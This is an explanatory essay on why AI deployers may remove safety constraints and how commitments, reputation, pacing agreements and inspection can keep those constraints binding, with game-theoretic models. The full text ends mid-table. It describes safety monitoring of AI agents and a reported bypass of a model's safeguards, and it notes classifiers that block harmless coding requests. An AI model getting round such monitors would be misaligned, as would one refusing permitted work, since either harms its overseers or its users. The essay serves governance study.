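# Commitment devices and deployers' incentives to remove safety constraints

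## Why a deployer may want to remove a safety constraint

A safety constraint is a limit on an AI system, or on the pace of its development, that lowers risk but reduces performance or requires extra money or time. Examples include a rule that makes a chatbot refuse questions about building weapons, and a monitor that raises an alarm when an AI agent (a system that acts through software tools) does something it should not. Whoever runs the system therefore always has a reason to remove the constraint, and that reason is strongest once the constraint has already helped them get a licence, win a customer or persuade a rival to hold back. Economists and game theorists have studied similar problems since the 1950s, mostly as problems of commitment and time inconsistency, and AI governance researchers now use the same tools.

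The developer builds the AI system, and the deployer decides in what form it runs. An operator is a customer who runs it under the developer's terms. One firm may be all three. An approver is someone whose consent the deployer wants: a regulator who can license the system, a customer who can buy it, or a rival who will hold back if the deployer does. The deployer first promises a constraint, and the approver then approves or refuses. Finally, the deployer keeps the constraint or removes it. Removing a constraint includes weakening or bypassing it as well as switching it off.

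### What constraints cost

Developers have published more detailed figures on the drawbacks of refusal rules than on those of other safety constraints. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, enforces some of its rules with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Anthropic reported in 2026 that the first version of these classifiers raised compute costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. For the next version, *Exstill* (2026), a paper on specialised chips for AI, cites Anthropic's estimate of roughly 1% of compute on one Claude model, and a refusal rate of 0.05% of harmless queries on another.

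Despite those figures, deployers may still have an incentive to remove a refusal rule, because the burden it imposes also depends on how much the developer thinks it has to block. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that passed queries on some topics to a weaker model. It said that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests. This figure is not directly comparable with the 0.05%, because a session holds many queries. Within weeks Anthropic introduced a stricter classifier, and conceded that it flagged benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic defended the trade-off for biology, where blocked requests also go to a less capable model, arguing that misuse could be catastrophic.

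Monitoring agents seems to take more compute than running the newer classifiers. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that inspects a model's internal activity at every token (each fragment of text it produces) and escalates suspicious cases to larger automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page staff, who should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI put the overhead at roughly 20% of the monitored inference compute (the compute used to run a model rather than train it), though the share varies a lot between workloads. In September 2026 OpenAI extended monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all tool-using inference in the external deployment of GPT-6 Astra, again at "significant compute cost".

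Testing slows development. In the August statement, OpenAI said that its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) was on hold while it did smaller-scale training and evaluations first. It had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. It said tighter security in its research clusters had meant "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure for them. All these numbers come from the firms that bear the costs, and a firm that wants to look careful has some reason to emphasize those costs, so the numbers are better read as orders of magnitude.

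What two weeks are worth depends on what rivals do with them. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled the cost as a "safety tax", the extra cost of deploying a system aligned with human values over an equivalent one that is not. In their model each developer buys compute and splits it between performance, $X_p$, and safety, $X_s$:

$$p = B X_p^{\beta}, \qquad s = A X_s^{\alpha} p^{-\theta}$$

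Here $p$ is performance, $s$ is safety and the other letters are constants. A developer's chance of winning the race is its performance divided by the total performance of all developers. The exponent $\theta$ sets the size of the tax. When $\theta$ is high, each gain in performance makes a given level of safety more expensive. When $\theta$ is zero or negative, there is little or no tax, and the deployer has no reason to remove a safety constraint. An example is a self-driving car that nobody would buy unless it were safe.

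Two equal developers each have a 50% chance of winning. If one moves a fifth of its compute from performance to safety and the other moves nothing, the first developer's chance falls to about 47% when $\beta = 0.5$, a value that Jensen and colleagues use in an illustration. The added safety benefits every player, because a disaster in this model hurts them all, but each developer counts only its own share of the damage when it decides how much to spend.

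### The approval game

A small game isolates the problem. The deployer's payoff comes first in each cell and the approver's second.

| | Deployer keeps the constraint | Deployer removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Approver approves | 6, 1 | 8, −1 |
| Approver refuses | 2, 0 | 3, 0 |

The numbers are illustrative, and the argument depends mostly on their order. Approval raises the deployer's payoff a lot, while the constraint lowers it by 2 with approval and by 1 without. A deployer still earns something after a refusal, because it can use the system internally or sell it where it needs nobody's consent. The approver gains from approving a constrained system and loses from approving an unconstrained one. Setting its payoff to zero after a refusal, with or without the constraint, is a simplification, and zero may be too high. OpenAI warned in its August statement that the risks of developing and testing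 models internally grow as the models become more capable, so a refusal might not protect the approver from harm.

The deployer moves last. If the approver has approved, the deployer gets 6 by keeping the constraint and 8 by removing it. If the approver has refused, the deployer gets 2 by keeping it and 3 by removing it. The deployer does better by removing the constraint in both cases, and the promise at the start doesn't change these payoffs. The approver can anticipate this, so it expects −1 from approving and 0 from refusing, and it refuses. The deployer then removes the constraint and gets 3. Both would have preferred approval with the constraint in place, which gives the deployer 6 and the approver 1.

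Now suppose the deployer can commit to keeping the constraint before the approver decides, in a way the approver can see. Approval now brings the approver 1, so it approves, and the deployer gets 6 instead of 3. The deployer should therefore be willing to pay up to 3 for a commitment device, meaning an arrangement that makes a promise impossible to break or leaves the one who made it worse off for breaking it. The deployer gains from giving up the option to remove the constraint because the approver would withhold approval if the deployer kept that option.

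In the same table, a deployer that convinces the approver it will keep the constraint and then removes it gets 8, which is 5 more than it gets from refusal and 2 more than from honest commitment. The deployer therefore does best when the approver believes a promise that does not bind. The approver knows this, so it has to judge how likely the deployer is to keep the constraint. If it puts that probability at $p$, approving is worth $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$ to it, so it approves only if $p$ is at least one half. A bare assurance gives it little reason to put $p$ that high, since a deployer that means to cheat would offer the same assurance.

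### Commitment and time inconsistency

*An Essay on Bargaining*, by the economist Thomas Schelling (1956), is the classic account of how people can gain from a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". In one example, a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000 makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, or else forfeit $5,000. If the seller can see the bet, she has to come down to his price. The essay became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, where Schelling (1980) treats promises in the same way. A company benefits from its "right to be sued" because nobody would lend it money otherwise. He argues that such a promise is necessary whenever an agreement leaves an incentive to cheat. In the approval game, that incentive is the gap between 8 and 6.

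A plan is time-inconsistent if it was best when announced but is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, illustrated this with a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody build houses there, and people would stay away if they were sure it would never build dams. But they know that once the houses stand, protecting them will be the best policy, so they build, and the government then builds the dams. This happens even though nobody is short-sighted, because a planner who decides afresh in the second period ignores how expectations of that decision affected people's choices in the first. A deployer that has won approval is in the same position, because it has already gained from being trusted, and that gain no longer gives it a reason to keep the constraint.

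Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, define a commitment as binding oneself to a course of action so that going back on it is impossible or would leave one significantly worse off. A commitment is credible when other actors believe that whoever made it will follow through. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) asks how the United States could assure its adversaries that it would not use a decisive lead in AI to trample them. It uses "commitment" more loosely, for any pledge about future action, but also holds that credibility depends on what the other side believes.

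A constraint is binding when keeping it is the deployer's best choice, given the chance that removal is detected and the consequences if it is. If the approver believes a promise that is not binding, the deployer removes the constraint and gets 8. If the promise is binding but the deployer cannot show this, the approver may disbelieve it and refuse. The deployer then still has the constraint and gets 2, the worst result in the table. Schelling made the same point about his house buyer, whose bet is a needless loss of flexibility unless the seller can see and understand it.

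*Demonstrating Restraint* distinguishes two mechanisms that carry over to the game. Costly signals either convey information about what an actor wants or change its incentives. Any penalty above 2 for removing the constraint would change the incentives, since it would reduce the payoff from 8 to below 6. Foreclosure guarantees make the action difficult or impossible, which amounts to deleting the right-hand column. Hammond and colleagues warn, however, that commitments can be mistaken, and that rigid ones prevent recourse when the stakes are high. The warning applies to safety constraints too. Anthropic said it would keep refining its stricter classifier to reduce false alarms, which a guarantee against all changes would prevent. If the guarantee allows changes, someone has to judge which are repairs and which are removals.

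### Who can see a removal

The value of a promise depends on observability, or how reliably others learn whether the constraint is in place. If everyone sees a removal at once and the approver can withdraw its approval just as fast, removing the constraint leads to refusal and a payoff of 3, while keeping it yields 6. The deployer then keeps the constraint even without a promise. Refusal rules come closest to this case because any customer can send the same requests twice, although the test covers only the service that customer receives. Kilo, a software company, ran the same tests on Fable 5 at its launch and again in July 2026, after Anthropic had retrained the classifier, to compare how often the safeguards handed a request to another model.

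In the intermediate case, a verifier (an outside party such as an auditor or a treaty inspector) detects the removal with probability $q$. Suppose that detection leads only to immediate loss of approval. Removal then brings the deployer 3 with probability $q$ and 8 otherwise, or $8 - 5q$ on average. This average falls below 6 once $q$ exceeds 0.4, so even a rather unreliable verifier could make the constraint binding, provided that the approver acts on what it learns. The inspection game adds penalties and the inspector's own incentives to this calculation. Testing before release is an example of the intermediate case. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested both the earlier and the newer safeguards on Fable 5, and according to Anthropic they agreed that the safeguards were extremely strong.

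When outsiders cannot see whether a deployer has removed a constraint, $q$ is zero and the approver refuses, which hurts even a deployer that would have kept its word. Monitoring inside a training cluster is close to this case, because a customer who uses the finished model cannot tell whether the monitors ran throughout its training or someone switched them off to recover the 20%. A pause in training is similar, since outsiders mostly know about it from the company's announcement. Schelling noted that "fulfillment is not always observable" and gave the example of an employee who agrees not to steal from inventory. The employer may have to base the agreement on something visible, such as a set level of missing stock, although stock can go missing for other reasons. Such noisy observation creates difficulties even for a deployer that has committed itself.

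Changes to written promises should be easy to detect, since anyone can read the text, but a reader still has to notice them. *Silent Revision* (2026) compares successive versions of developers' published safety frameworks. Its main example is Anthropic's commitment to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its ability to scale outran its ability to comply with its own safety procedures. Version 2.0 of the framework replaced this with a commitment to act promptly to reduce interim risk, and the study found no account of the change from the company. Changing a promise is different from switching off a working safeguard, but an approver who relied on the old text would have been just as mistaken about what it was getting.

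### Developers, operators and regulators

The game treats the deployer as one player, but in practice a constraint burdens different firms in different ways, so more than one may want to remove it. The developer initially pays for extra compute, though it can pass the cost on, while blocked requests hurt the operator. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) write in *Classifier Fallback & Billing*, a guide for firms that build on Fable 5, that the model's safeguards "limit its performance" in areas that include offensive cybersecurity and biology, and that automated checks run on every request. A security firm or a biology laboratory could gain from getting round those checks even if the developer fully intended to keep them.

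The developer can easily lift safety constraints. Alongside Fable 5, Anthropic offered a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with the safeguards lifted in some areas. Anthropic announced this, so the release broke no promise and was not a removal in the sense used here. But it shows that the same model can run with or without a constraint. Checking the model alone would therefore not show which version a given customer receives.

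The regulator has a commitment problem too. Suppose it announces that it will withdraw approval from any deployer that removes a constraint. By the time it discovers a removal, hospitals and businesses may have come to rely on the system, and withdrawal will hurt them. In the game, the regulator loses 1 if it leaves the approval in place. If it would lose more than 1 by withdrawing approval, it does better to do nothing, and a deployer that foresees this can remove the constraint without fear of losing approval. The government in the flood plain example has the same problem and ends up building the dams. Schelling saw this weakness in threats generally, because once the forbidden act has happened, the reason for carrying out the threat has gone. He also thought vague terms made the problem worse. In 1950 the US agency that administered Marshall Plan aid said it would reward countries with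 sound policies and penalise the rest, but it had not fixed the base amounts, so nobody could have checked afterwards whether it had done either.

Governments do sometimes intervene. According to Kilo, the US government ordered Anthropic to take Fable 5 offline three days after its launch, after Amazon researchers reported a way around its safeguards, and the model returned on July 1 with the retrained classifier. This is one case, reported on a software vendor's blog, and it concerned a safeguard that outsiders had defeated rather than one the deployer had dropped. Few customers can have depended on the model so soon after launch, so the case is weak evidence of what a regulator would do after a year of use.

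The five main views on what would make a deployer keep its promise are that developers will restrain themselves, that inspection and penalties can make removing a constraint unprofitable, that developers gain from rules that bind them, that the constraint should be built into the AI system, and that a constraint doesn't bind anyone unless someone can see it.

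## The case that developers will restrain themselves

A developer that removes a safety constraint can lose the trust of customers and rivals, and it raises the chance of a disaster that would ruin every firm in the industry, including itself. If these harms are large enough, developers could restrain themselves without an outside enforcer. Anthropic has long argued that caution can also be good for business. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls the aim a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety. He now thinks that investing in safety is not enough, and that developers also need pacing, which means advancing AI capability more slowly than they could.

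### What a broken promise costs

Suppose that the deployer in the approval game returns every year with a new model, and that an approver who has caught it cheating never approves again. A removal then brings 2 extra this year, 8 instead of 6, but costs 3 in every later year, when the deployer gets 3 instead of 6. Let $\delta$ be what a payoff of 1 next year is worth to the deployer today, and $q$ the chance that the approver notices the removal. Keeping the constraint is the better choice when

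$$2 \le q \cdot \frac{3\delta}{1-\delta}$$

With $\delta = 0.9$ the right-hand side is $27q$, so the deployer keeps the constraint if the chance of discovery is above about 7%, compared with 40% in the one-off game. A firm that expects many more years of business may therefore keep the constraint even when outsiders see little of what it does.

Reputation may not deter a deployer when a single removal is worth far more than usual. If a removal would bring this deployer 30 instead of 2, perhaps because it decides who leads the market, even certain discovery doesn't deter it, since the most it can lose is 27. A firm that may run out of money next year also has little future trade to protect. Permanent refusal is probably too harsh an assumption anyway, because both sides would do better to resume trading after a breach.

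People also have to agree that there was a breach. Anthropic rewrote its safety framework in February 2026 and dropped several earlier commitments. The blogger thezvi then considered how far the company had broken promises in part of an essay, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

### A disaster that would ruin every firm

Reputation restrains a firm only if others punish it, whereas a shared disaster would destroy the firm's own profits. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows when the risk of such a disaster is enough to make two profit-maximising firms slow down without government intervention.

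At every moment each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). Its capability $A$ is the sum of its past speeds, and the frontier is the capability of whichever firm is ahead. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of safety research or of society's preparedness, advances at a fixed speed $g$ between 0 and 1. The danger depends on the frontier's distance above the threshold, $D$. The hazard $\lambda$, meaning the rate at which disaster strikes, is

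$$\lambda(D) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } D \le 0 \\ \lambda_0 + \phi(D) & \text{if } D > 0 \end{cases}$$

where $\phi$ starts at zero and never falls as the distance grows. Until a disaster, firm $i$ with rival $j$ earns profit at the rate $e^{\alpha A_i - \beta A_j}$, with $\alpha > \beta > 0$. Its profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. Because $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, both firms earn more when both advance equally. A disaster ends both firms' profits permanently. The firms ignore everyone else's losses, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if they counted some of them.

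Suppose both firms start exactly at the threshold. If they pace, they advance at speed $g$, their profits grow at the rate $g(\alpha-\beta)$, and they run no risk. With a discount rate $r$, pacing is worth this much per unit of current profit:

$$P(0) = \frac{1}{r - g(\alpha-\beta)}$$

If they race, their profits grow faster, at the rate $\alpha-\beta$, but the frontier pulls away from the threshold at speed $1-g$ and the hazard mounts. Racing is worth

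$$R(0) = \int_0^\infty \exp\left\{-(r-\alpha+\beta)t - \int_0^t \lambda\big((1-g)s\big)\,ds\right\}dt$$

The effective hazard, $\lambda^{\text{eff}}$, reduces this changing risk to one number. It is the constant hazard that would make racing worth exactly $R(0)$:

$$R(0) = \frac{1}{r - (\alpha-\beta) + \lambda^{\text{eff}}}$$

Joint pacing is at least as good as joint racing when its denominator is no larger, that is, when $r - g(\alpha-\beta) \le r - (\alpha-\beta) + \lambda^{\text{eff}}$. This simplifies to

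$$\lambda^{\text{eff}} \ge (1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$$

The right-hand side is the profit growth that the firms give up by pacing. If $g = 0.5$ and $\alpha-\beta = 0.04$, with time in years, it is 0.02 a year. Racing would then raise profits by about 4% a year and pacing by about 2%, so the firms do better by pacing if racing carries an effective disaster risk of at least about 2% a year. This condition is harder to meet as AI becomes more lucrative. With the same $g$ and $\alpha-\beta = 0.4$, racing raises profits by roughly half each year, and the firms would pace only if they believed the effective hazard was at least 0.2, or about an 18% chance of disaster a year.

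### When each firm would actually pace

Both firms may race even if they prefer joint pacing to joint racing, because each considers what it could gain by changing its own speed. Fudenberg and Koh therefore look for equilibria, in which neither firm can gain by changing its strategy alone. They compare a pacing strategy with a racing strategy of always advancing at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, a firm that is behind races until it catches up, and the leader chooses its best response, which may be to stop and wait. Once the firms are level at the threshold, both advance at speed $g$. The examples in the table use the illustrative values $g = 0.5$, $\alpha = 0.10$ and $\beta = 0.06$.

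| Effective hazard | In the example | Which strategies are equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ | Below 0.02 | Racing only |
| From $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ to $(1-g)\alpha$ | 0.02 to 0.05 | Both racing and pacing |
| Above $(1-g)\alpha$ | Above 0.05 | Pacing only |

The lower cutoff is the same as in the comparison of payoffs. A firm that races alone from the threshold sets the frontier, so it faces the same risk as in a joint race. It also earns at least as much, because its rival can't be ahead of it. It can therefore secure $R(0)$ whatever the rival does. When $R(0)$ exceeds the value of pacing, no agreement to pace will last.

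The upper cutoff applies to a firm that is slightly ahead of a rival that never slows down. If the firm slows down alone, it loses growth at the full rate $\alpha$ and is still harmed by its rival's advance, whereas in a joint slowdown each firm avoids that harm. Slowing down alone is therefore worthwhile only at a higher hazard than slowing down jointly.

Between the cutoffs in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm does best to pace if it expects its rival to pace, and to race if it expects its rival to race, even though both would prefer pacing. This differs from the game to which Axios compares the developers' situation in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), in which each player does best by defecting whatever the other does. In one numerical example, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit,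 compared with 0.3448 if it races at once. The difference is only about 1.5%, but it is enough to make the leader race if it expects its rival to.

Public statements might help firms coordinate in this region. Axios quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying "We may have to pace the rate of AI development". In September he and Elon Musk, who leads xAI, backed Amodei's call, although Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* (2026) notes that neither fully endorsed his plan. But such statements, like any bare assurance, are weak evidence of intent.

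Each firm's threat to race could also keep its rival pacing. In a version of the model in which the hazard never exceeds $(1-g)\alpha$, both firms can agree to pace, and to race forever if either one stops pacing. Fudenberg and Koh show that this agreement sustains permanent pacing exactly when pacing is worth at least as much as racing.

Safety research can make pacing easier or harder to sustain. If it makes the threshold advance faster, both cutoffs fall relative to the hazard, and pacing becomes easier. If it makes the technology less dangerous at every distance above the threshold, the effective hazard falls and the firms may start to race.

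Restraint also depends on how far safety lags at the start. Suppose the hazard is 0.03 everywhere above the threshold and the discount rate is 0.06, with the other values as in the table. Two level firms would then stop and wait for safety to catch up if the wait took no more than about five years, and would race if it took longer. Amodei writes that safety work is falling further behind. If he is right, restraint may get harder to start the longer developers put it off.

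### Hidden progress

The analysis so far assumes that each firm sees the other's capability immediately. In practice, developers use new models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag $L$ between developing a capability and deploying it. The capability becomes visible, earns profits and creates risk only once it is deployed, so a firm that breaks the agreement can race unseen for the whole lag. By the time its rival finds out and starts racing too, the violator has a lead of $L(1-g)$, which the rival can never close.

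For a hazard that stays between the two cutoffs, pacing holds only up to a maximum lag, $L^*$. Below the lower cutoff pacing fails at any lag, and above the upper cutoff an equilibrium with pacing exists at every lag. With the values used above, $L^*$ is about nine years at a hazard of 0.03, a little over four years at 0.025, and zero at 0.02. The nine-year figure depends on the example's slow profit growth. If every rate is ten times as high, so that racing raises profits by half each year, $L^*$ falls from about nine years to about eleven months.

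Firms could therefore gain by committing to reveal their internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest doing this through an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with nearly the same access to a developer's systems and staff as an employee. Their example is METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. The firms would still restrain themselves, but each would rely on an outsider to learn what the other is doing.

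### If-then commitments

Developers have written a similar rule into their safety policies as if-then commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023 and now works at Anthropic, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank. The developer promises that if a model has capability X, it will delay deployment or development until risk mitigations Y are in place.

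His main example is a model that could advise a novice on building a chemical or biological weapon. The tripwire, his term for the capability that triggers the commitment, might be the ability to give a malicious person a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10%. This person might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. A developer whose model reached the tripwire could deploy it only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice. It would also have to store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, so securely that terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that could not store the weights this securely should not deploy the model or even keep it.

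This promise resembles the pacing strategy in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The available mitigations serve as the safety threshold, and the developer may advance freely below it but must wait on reaching it. The developer gives up little until the tripwire is near, so both people who think the danger is remote and those who think it is imminent can accept the promise. It also gives a company's safety and security teams a target to prepare for. Karnofsky hoped that developers would compete to have strong mitigations ready, since they could not release powerful models without them.

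The developer itself usually decides whether it has reached a threshold. The most direct test would be to have novices build a weapon with the model's help. Nobody can run that test, so developers use easier tasks and leave a safety margin. This leaves room for judgement, which the developer has a reason to exercise in its own favour. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI's analysis of the company's revised framework, reports that Anthropic recognised this problem in its earlier rules. Reaching a higher threshold would have triggered very costly mitigations or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that it had reached one.

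Karnofsky also suggested that early commitments could include an escape clause that lets a developer stop complying if a noncompliant rival is close to building a more capable model. The clause protects a careful firm from a reckless one, much as the threat to race does in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But it makes each promise depend on what the developer believes about its rivals, and if their progress is hidden, a firm could invoke the clause by mistake or as an excuse.

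Karnofsky did not expect voluntary commitments alone to keep risks low or to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. He saw them as a way to try out rules that regulators could later enforce. Others in the industry take a similar view. Amodei, quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, thinks "the most effective method of pacing is via regulation" that covers all the leading US companies, including those unwilling to cooperate. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for AI legislation and lists voluntary steps that Anthropic has taken towards them. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI has argued that democratic governments, rather than "private companies acting alone", must ultimately set the rules.

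### A race for a prize

The economist Li Gan is more pessimistic about self-restraint than Fudenberg and Koh. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models $N$ labs that compete for a commercial prize, where a catastrophe at any one lab would destroy what all of them own. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI automates machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab devotes a fixed share $x$ of its compute, which it chooses, to research into stronger models, 5% to safety, and the rest to serving customers. The period ends at the arrival date $T(x)$, which is earlier when $x$ is higher.

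Lab $n$ maximises

$$U_n = S \cdot e^{-rT(x_n)} \cdot (B + p_n \Pi)$$

with

$$S = e^{-[H(x_1) + \dots + H(x_N)]/N}, \qquad p_n = \frac{e^{-\kappa T(x_n)}}{e^{-\kappa T(x_1)} + \dots + e^{-\kappa T(x_N)}}$$

The first factor, $S$, is the probability that no lab causes a catastrophe, where $H(x_m)/N$ is the cumulative hazard from lab $m$. The second factor discounts the payoff for the time it takes to arrive. $B$ is the value of the lab without the prize, $\Pi$ is the prize, and $p_n$ is the lab's chance of winning it. The constant $\kappa$ measures how much a head start helps. In Gan's main calibration, a lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with one third if all three labs were level.

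Two forces make the labs go faster than they would if they chose their pace together. The first is the contest between them. Arriving a month earlier improves a lab's odds at its rivals' expense, but if every lab arrives a month earlier, nobody's odds change. The second is what Gan calls the hazard externality. As in the safety-tax model, each lab counts only its own share of the damage it risks.

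Gan measures both forces against the value of a month, $V$, which is the reduction in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay by all the labs. When one lab alone speeds up enough to save a month, it adds $V/N$ to the industry's hazard. In return it gains $r$ from arriving sooner and $\kappa(N-1)\pi/N$ from better odds, where $\pi$ is the prize's share of the industry's total value. It stops speeding up when the cost equals the gain, and multiplying both sides by $N$ gives

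$$V = Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi$$

A common rule binds every lab to the one research share that maximises their joint payoff. It stops at $V = r$, because one of the labs gets the prize anyway. With three labs, $r = 0.25\%$ a month, $\kappa = 0.075$ and $\pi = 0.5$, a racing lab accepts a month of delay only if the delay cuts cumulative hazard by about 8.3 percentage points, while under the common rule 0.25 points is enough. A pledge to follow the common pace would not hold, because each lab would gain by speeding up again.

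| Three labs, each with 5% of compute for safety | Share of compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Separate choices, but speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule that may delay arrival by at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule without a limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

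Devoting more compute to safety helps less than one might expect. If every lab must devote 25% of its compute to safety, the risk falls from 75% to 53.6% under racing and from 5.8% to 4.1% under a common rule. Racing labs offset part of the benefit by raising their research share from 50% to 75%, the most the requirement allows. Gan concludes that the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but does not limit speed, would not slow the race.

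Restraint by one lab achieves a bit more than a quarter of what a common rule would. If one of the three labs slows to the share the common rule would set, the others cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%.

The direction of this result seems more trustworthy than its size, because all these figures depend on assumed inputs. Gan took the 18 months, the 75% risk and the number of labs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calls them illustrative. He also assumed that racing labs would put half their compute into research, and then fitted $\kappa$ so that they would choose to. The 69 months are the model's output from these inputs. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule reduces it to 3.8%, a drop of 21 percentage points instead of 69. If the risk at full speed is below about 11.8%, no value of $\kappa$ reproduces the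 assumed research share.

The number of competitors also matters. To accept a month of delay, a racing lab requires a hazard reduction of 5.0 percentage points when there are two labs and 10.6 when there are four. Self-restraint should therefore be easiest in an industry with few firms, but some critics of pacing fear such concentration. The American Conservative argues that pacing would create a cartel of established companies and impose burdens that newcomers could not meet. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself and observes that Anthropic is currently winning the race that its chief executive wants to slow.

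### Why the two models disagree

The most important difference is that Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to each other. A firm that slows down can speed up again if its rival does not follow, and a firm considering racing has to think about what its rival will do next. In Gan's model, each lab chooses one research share for the whole takeoff period, so no lab can reward restraint or punish a violation, and promises that depend on the other side's conduct cannot work. Gan lists this as a limit of the model and studies detection and response times separately, in a game between two countries.

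The benefits of a lead also differ between Fudenberg and Koh's model and Gan's. In Fudenberg and Koh's, a lead raises profits gradually, and the firm behind still earns something. Gan adds a prize that only one lab can win, so a small head start can be worth a great deal. When he makes the prize independent of speed, the labs slow down dramatically, even though each still chooses for itself.

The two models also differ in how risk arises. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can avoid danger completely by staying at the safety threshold, and only the leader's capability creates risk. A leader that speeds up therefore bears the full increase in the hazard to its own profits. In Gan's model, every lab adds to the danger, and the other labs' contributions remain when one lab holds back.

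Although the models differ elsewhere, both make self-restraint more plausible when a firm cannot gain a private lead. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, if progress stays hidden from a rival for long enough and the hazard is not too high, a firm can build a lasting lead before the rival responds, and pacing collapses. Gan finds that the labs in his model would slow to the common pace if each published its capability findings immediately, because no lab could then get ahead and each would bear all the hazard that its research adds. He warns that in practice labs publish with delays and keep some research secret.

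The disaster argument also applies to only some constraints. A developer that breaks an agreement on pace may raise the risk for the whole industry, but one that quietly loosens a refusal rule for a profitable customer will rarely endanger its own survival. For such constraints, self-restraint has to depend mostly on concern for reputation, and therefore on the chance that somebody notices the change.

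## The case for inspection and penalties

Supporters of inspection want a verifier to look for removed safety constraints, and a law or contract to penalise deployers who are caught. Their reasoning goes back to the economist Gary Becker, who in 1968 described crime as a rational choice. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, summarise his idea as an offender weighing the gain from misconduct against the probability of detection and the severity of the punishment. Game theorists worked on a similar problem in arms control during the 1960s. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, survey the research that followed, including applications to auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance.

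### How often a verifier has to inspect

Suppose removing the constraint gains the deployer $g$. The verifier inspects with probability $q$, and an inspection reveals a removal with probability $d$, the detection probability. The overall chance of discovery, which was a single number in the approval game, is now the product $qd$. A deployer that the verifier catches loses the gain and pays a fine $F$. On average, removal therefore brings the deployer

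$$(1-qd)\,g - qd\,F$$

more than keeping the constraint does. The constraint is binding when this average is zero or less, which means

$$qd\,(g+F) \ge g$$

$F$ is everything a caught deployer loses in addition to the gain, including losses that aren't legal fines. In the approval game, $g$ is 2 and the lost approval makes $F$ equal to 3, so the threshold is again 40%.

With the same gain, a fine of 18 and a 0.5 probability that an inspection detects a removal, the verifier has to inspect at least 20% of deployments to deter removal. If the fine is only 2, it has to inspect all of them. If the detection probability then falls to 0.4, no inspection rate is high enough, because a deployer that is certain it will be inspected still expects to gain 0.4 from removal. The fine would have to rise to at least 3 to deter it.

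| Inspection rate needed when $g=2$ | $d=0.4$ | $d=0.5$ | $d=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine of 2 | No rate suffices | 100% | 62.5% |
| Fine of 18 | 25% | 20% | 12.5% |
| Fine of 38 | 12.5% | 10% | 6.25% |

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same logic to companies that handle personal data. If an auditor checks 8 of a company's 20 controls and spots a deficiency in a checked control 80% of the time, the chance of catching any given deficiency is 32% in one audit and about 69% over three annual audits. The book concludes that raising the detection rate, or choosing better which controls to check, matters more than adding auditors. The formula alone doesn't support this, since doubling the number of controls checked helps exactly as much as doubling the detection rate. The argument depends on cost, because automated checks can raise the detection rate for almost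 nothing, whereas auditors are expensive. Whether automated checks are as cheap for AI safety constraints depends on how well a verifier can tell one version of a system from another.

The three-audit figure needs care because a deployer that removes a constraint for three years is more likely to be caught but also earns the gain three times. Repeated inspection therefore helps most when the fine covers the whole period or when the deployer gets most of the gain at the start.

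### Why a higher fine may not reduce removals

So far the inspection rate has been fixed, but a verifier also has costs. Suppose an inspection costs it $c=1$ and catching a violation is worth $v=20$, because the verifier can then have the constraint restored before any harm occurs. It loses 20 if a removal goes undetected. With $F=18$ and $d=0.5$, the average payoffs are as follows, with the deployer's listed first and measured relative to keeping the constraint.

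| | Verifier inspects | Verifier does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
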